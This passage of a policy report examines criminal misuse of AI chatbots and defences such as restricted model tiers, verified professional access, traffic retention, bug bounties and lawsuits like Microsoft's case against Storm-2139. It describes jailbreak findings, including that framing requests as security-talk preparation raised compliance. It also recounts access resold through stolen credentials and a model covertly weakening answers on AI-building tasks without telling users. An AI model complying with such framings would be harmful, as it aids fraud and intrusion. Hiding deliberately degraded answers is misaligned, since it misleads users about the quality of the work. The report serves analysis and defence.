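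Still, the hackers in Anthropic's cases stole access to Claude when they could have downloaded a model for free. They may have wanted a better model, or someone else to pay for the computing. In either case, open models were not a perfect substitute for them. AI services sold to criminals have sometimes worked poorly. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed* describes an earlier test in which such services generated 39 programs that were complete enough to compile. Seven launched successful attacks, but none targeted the flaw that the researchers had asked for.

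The 4-to-7-month gap hardly matters for fraud by text, because romance scammers don't need the latest abilities. In the tests by Mai and colleagues, the model that complied most readily was an altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old. An open model that writes well enough for these scams today will still write well enough for them later.

Offenders can also use people and older tools, as the dating-app studio did when it hired workers for the video calls Claude couldn't make. Europol reports that makers of AI-generated child abuse images often use their own computers to run models trained on real abuse material. Chatbot companies can't stop that by changing their filters.

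Much illegal use, such as the romance scammers' translations, also requires no jailbreak. In tests by Mai and colleagues, simple jailbreaks placed in the model's standing instructions made no measurable difference. Giving requests a harmless-sounding purpose, such as preparing a security talk, raised readiness for use by 0.86 points on average and information by 1.20. Europol reports that criminals frequently rely on jailbroken public models, but counting jailbreaks would miss much of the illegal use, and stopping every jailbreak would not prevent that use.

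### Scope, frequency and severity

The evidence is strongest for scope, the range of offences a chatbot can help commit. The previous sections described tests and real cases in which images, voices and agents did things text alone couldn't. These functions are also spreading quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available MCP tools for agents, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read information, analysed it or acted on the outside world. Its labels matched those of human checkers 81% of the time.

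Tools that take actions, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The number of servers (packages of tools) that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These functions let an agent carry out a fraud instead of just advising on it.

Stein didn't measure misuse, and 90% of the downloads were for software development and other computing work. Download figures existed for only about a fifth of the servers, and agents may never have used some of the tools that people downloaded. The study therefore shows that more agents could commit more kinds of offence, but it doesn't show whether illegal use has grown.

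Offences that cannot exist without a particular function have clearly become more frequent. AI-generated child abuse images are the plainest example, and Europol says police detect them increasingly often. For older crimes such as fraud, extortion and hacking, none of these sources separates the effect of new functions from everything else that changed. Trends can conflict even within one type of crime. Reports of financial sexual extortion to NCMEC, the US centre for missing and exploited children, rose by about 70% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Between the full years 2024 and 2025, extortion complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 or over fell from 12,618 to 9,111. Offenders had the same image and text generators in both cases, so these functions can't fully explain the trends.

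On severity, the FBI's figures at first suggest a large effect. The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Dividing losses by complaints within each type of crime gives a less consistent picture:

| Type of crime | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email fraud | $224,000 | $123,000 |
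| Investment fraud | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Tech support fraud | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and similar fraud | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Employment fraud | $18,000 | $15,000 |

Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other crimes, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. That difference accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in average loss between the two groups. The figure for business email fraud comes from 135 AI-related complaints, so a few very large thefts could have produced it. In romance and tech support fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost less on average.

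These averages measure the loss per victim, which agents may affect less than the number of victims each offender can reach. The ShinyHunters break-ins show that agents can increase that number. Measuring the harm agents add in general would require comparing offenders who use them with similar offenders who don't, and police rarely learn enough about either group to do that.

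## Limiting functions and users as well as content

A content filter has to classify a request by its words, but a defender and a criminal can send the same words. A company can avoid some of these decisions by limiting what its chatbot can do or by checking who wants to use it for risky work. The company can also keep records, close accounts and invite people to report bypasses, which helps it catch misuse it failed to prevent.

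Anthropic used most of these measures together in June 2026, when it released one model as two products at the same price. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of companies that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

### Removing or weakening a function

The simplest limit is to leave a function out. If the bakery never connects its chatbot to the bank card, no jailbreak can make the chatbot spend money. But honest customers lose the function too. A determined offender can still connect a similar tool to an open-weight model or hire a person, as the dating-app studio did for its video calls.

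Developers can leave out a tool more easily than a skill, so Anthropic relied on safeguards to keep users from accessing Fable 5's hacking abilities. When Anthropic set its classifiers to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test, so it shows how much they withhold from ordinary users but provides little evidence of how well they resist jailbreaks.

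In the product itself, Anthropic sent flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, arguing that users would much prefer an answer from that model to a refusal. This limits uplift, because the user gets nothing better than a model already on sale would give. The company can also flag more requests, because false positives inconvenience users less.

The policy fails if a jailbreak gets past the classifier, because the stronger model then answers. The weaker model may also be capable enough to do harm, and it improves over time. By August, Anthropic was sending some biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The researcher who studied how bird flu adapts to mammals used only models weaker than either.

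At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI, without telling users when it did so. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the model's system card, which said the methods included changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors. These vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, much as researchers did to switch refusals on and off. Because users weren't told, an engineer could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

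Hiding a limit can make sense against attackers, because a visible block helps them work out which wordings to change. But honest users can't tell a hidden limit from a hard problem, so they don't know to try another model. Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed it, so that Fable 5 refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user either way. The article still objected to the limit itself, because the limit restricts people who might build competitors to Anthropic's products.

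### Verified access for professionals

A company can offer a function only to people who prove who they are, instead of withholding it from everyone. Anthropic separates these permissions by subject. It planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 that lacks the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Access to the Mythos models has remained narrow. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, as available only to approved partners.

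Google's similar programme, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cybersecurity guardrails, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

OpenAI began its own programme in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from an attacker or a defender, and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had hindered legitimate work. In April, the company said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

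The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and Red for work that includes writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as ones about bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Access | Who can get it | Model tested | Advanced requests completed |
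|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few exceptions | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own safety training still makes it refuse nearly all of these requests. OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them. The test measures whether a model complies and doesn't show whether its answers are correct.

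Verification helps by changing the mix of people who send a request. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 people who asked for flaws in a login page were intruders, so blocking the request made sense only if the harm from helping an intruder was more than 99 times the benefit of helping an honest person. Suppose 400 honest people and one intruder pass an identity check. The threshold for blocking that group rises to 400 times the benefit. The other 599 people include nine intruders, so the threshold for them falls to about 66 times.

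If the harm is 200 times the benefit, the company would have refused everyone before the check, and it can now help 400 honest people. If the harm is 80 times the benefit, the company would have helped everyone before the check, but it now has a reason to refuse the 590 honest people who didn't pass. Verified access can therefore leave people without credentials worse off than if the programme didn't exist.

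According to OpenAI's help pages, an individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which means a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. Individuals can't apply for Red. In November 2026, Blue did not yet loosen refusals on OpenAI's strongest general models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so independent researchers could use them only with the standard safeguards. However, OpenAI was widening early tests of Astra for Blue users.

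Restricting who can use a model can slow defensive work. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model released that month to a handful of approved customers, to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. Maintainers of smaller projects who lack access have to find such flaws with a weaker model or hope that an approved team looks for them. But the same results are the best argument for restricting the model, because a criminal with access could have found those flaws first.

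An identity check can't establish what someone intends. It would have hindered the spies who told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms, since they would have needed a convincing company behind them. It would do less against the North Korean programmers who got real jobs under false identities, because one of them might be hired by an approved company and use its access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This should keep an agent from attacking the wrong system by accident, but a malicious user can lie about which systems he has permission to test.

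### Records, bans and bounties

Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many sessions and accounts, so Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stored traffic can help reveal a stolen customer login, because the account starts to behave differently.

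The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers. Nothing changed for people on ordinary consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Anthropic promised not to train models on the newly stored data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

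Many customers still found the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a bank's may contain information that could move share prices. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic acknowledged that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers".

In September 2026, Anthropic offered a compromise in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse. The software sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, according to the technology news site The Stack.

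This protects privacy much better, but it relies on the customer to act on the warnings. That works when an outsider has stolen the customer's login, but it may fail when the offender is the customer or the employee who reviews the warnings. An attack on several customers' accounts may also be harder to piece together if each customer holds its own records. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero data retention. The live filters still check their requests, but there is no stored history to search.

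When a company identifies an offender, it can close the account, but this helps less if new accounts are cheap. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that a group in Vietnam created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts to sell to other criminals before Microsoft seized its infrastructure. The seizure cut fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. These were general Microsoft accounts, but a criminal market could supply chatbot accounts in the same way. Bans also do little against offenders who use stolen keys.

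Companies also pay or invite outsiders to find bypasses before criminals do. Participants in a bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers before its launch and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress in a brief test, which suggests that the result partly reflects who took part. For the most severe reports, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the problem. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

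A bounty programme reveals only the methods that people choose to report. Someone who could make money from a working jailbreak has little reason to report it, and even less if the programme pays nothing, like Anthropic's current one for Fable 5. Honest researchers may still report the jailbreaks they find, which lets the company fix flaws that criminals might later have found on their own.

### What the law adds

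A person who commits fraud or breaks into a computer is liable whether or not a chatbot helped. Lawmakers have also created new offences for some uses of AI. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Such laws can deter people whom no filter would stop, but police have to identify the offender, who may live in another country.

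A company can also sue people who sell ways around its safeguards. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that members collected customers' login details that had leaked online, used them to get into AI services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and altered what the services would do. It alleges that they then resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

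Microsoft divides the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Going after the first two groups could stop many users at once. The stolen logins gave Microsoft a clearer case than a jailbreak alone would have, because a customer who tricks a chatbot through her own account may have broken only the terms of service.

The court quickly issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Some members began blaming one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Members also posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering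 with possible criminal investigations.

The main outcome on record is disruption. According to Microsoft's list of its cases, which has entries up to June 2026, the court order cut off the group's revenue, but the list records no final judgment, arrest or conviction. It does record punishments in other cases. In February 2026, for example, an Egyptian court sentenced sellers of phishing kits to two to three years in prison, more than a year after Microsoft had seized their domains. Seizing a website can therefore work within weeks, but punishing the people behind it takes much longer and depends on the authorities where they live.

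The law can also place duties on the company that offers a function. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. This limits how far a picture spreads, but only after someone has published it. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to act earlier, by assessing the risk of illegal content before they make a significant change. As part of its investigation of X over Grok, Ofcom is examining whether X did so.

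When Ofcom opened that investigation, the Act mainly covered services that let people share content or search the web. A chatbot that only answered its own user could fall outside it, even if it made the same pictures. The British government announced in February 2026 it would extend the law to all chatbots.

Product limits and identity checks don't apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. They have no account to lose and leave no records with a company. When OpenAI started its programme, it expected capable open-weight models to become widely available and wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

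That head start lasts until open models catch up. If AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months held for Mythos 5, open models would match its June 2026 abilities between October 2026 and January 2027, though the most advanced abilities may take longer. Criminal law still applies to people who use open models, but investigators have to build a case without a company's record of what the offender asked for.
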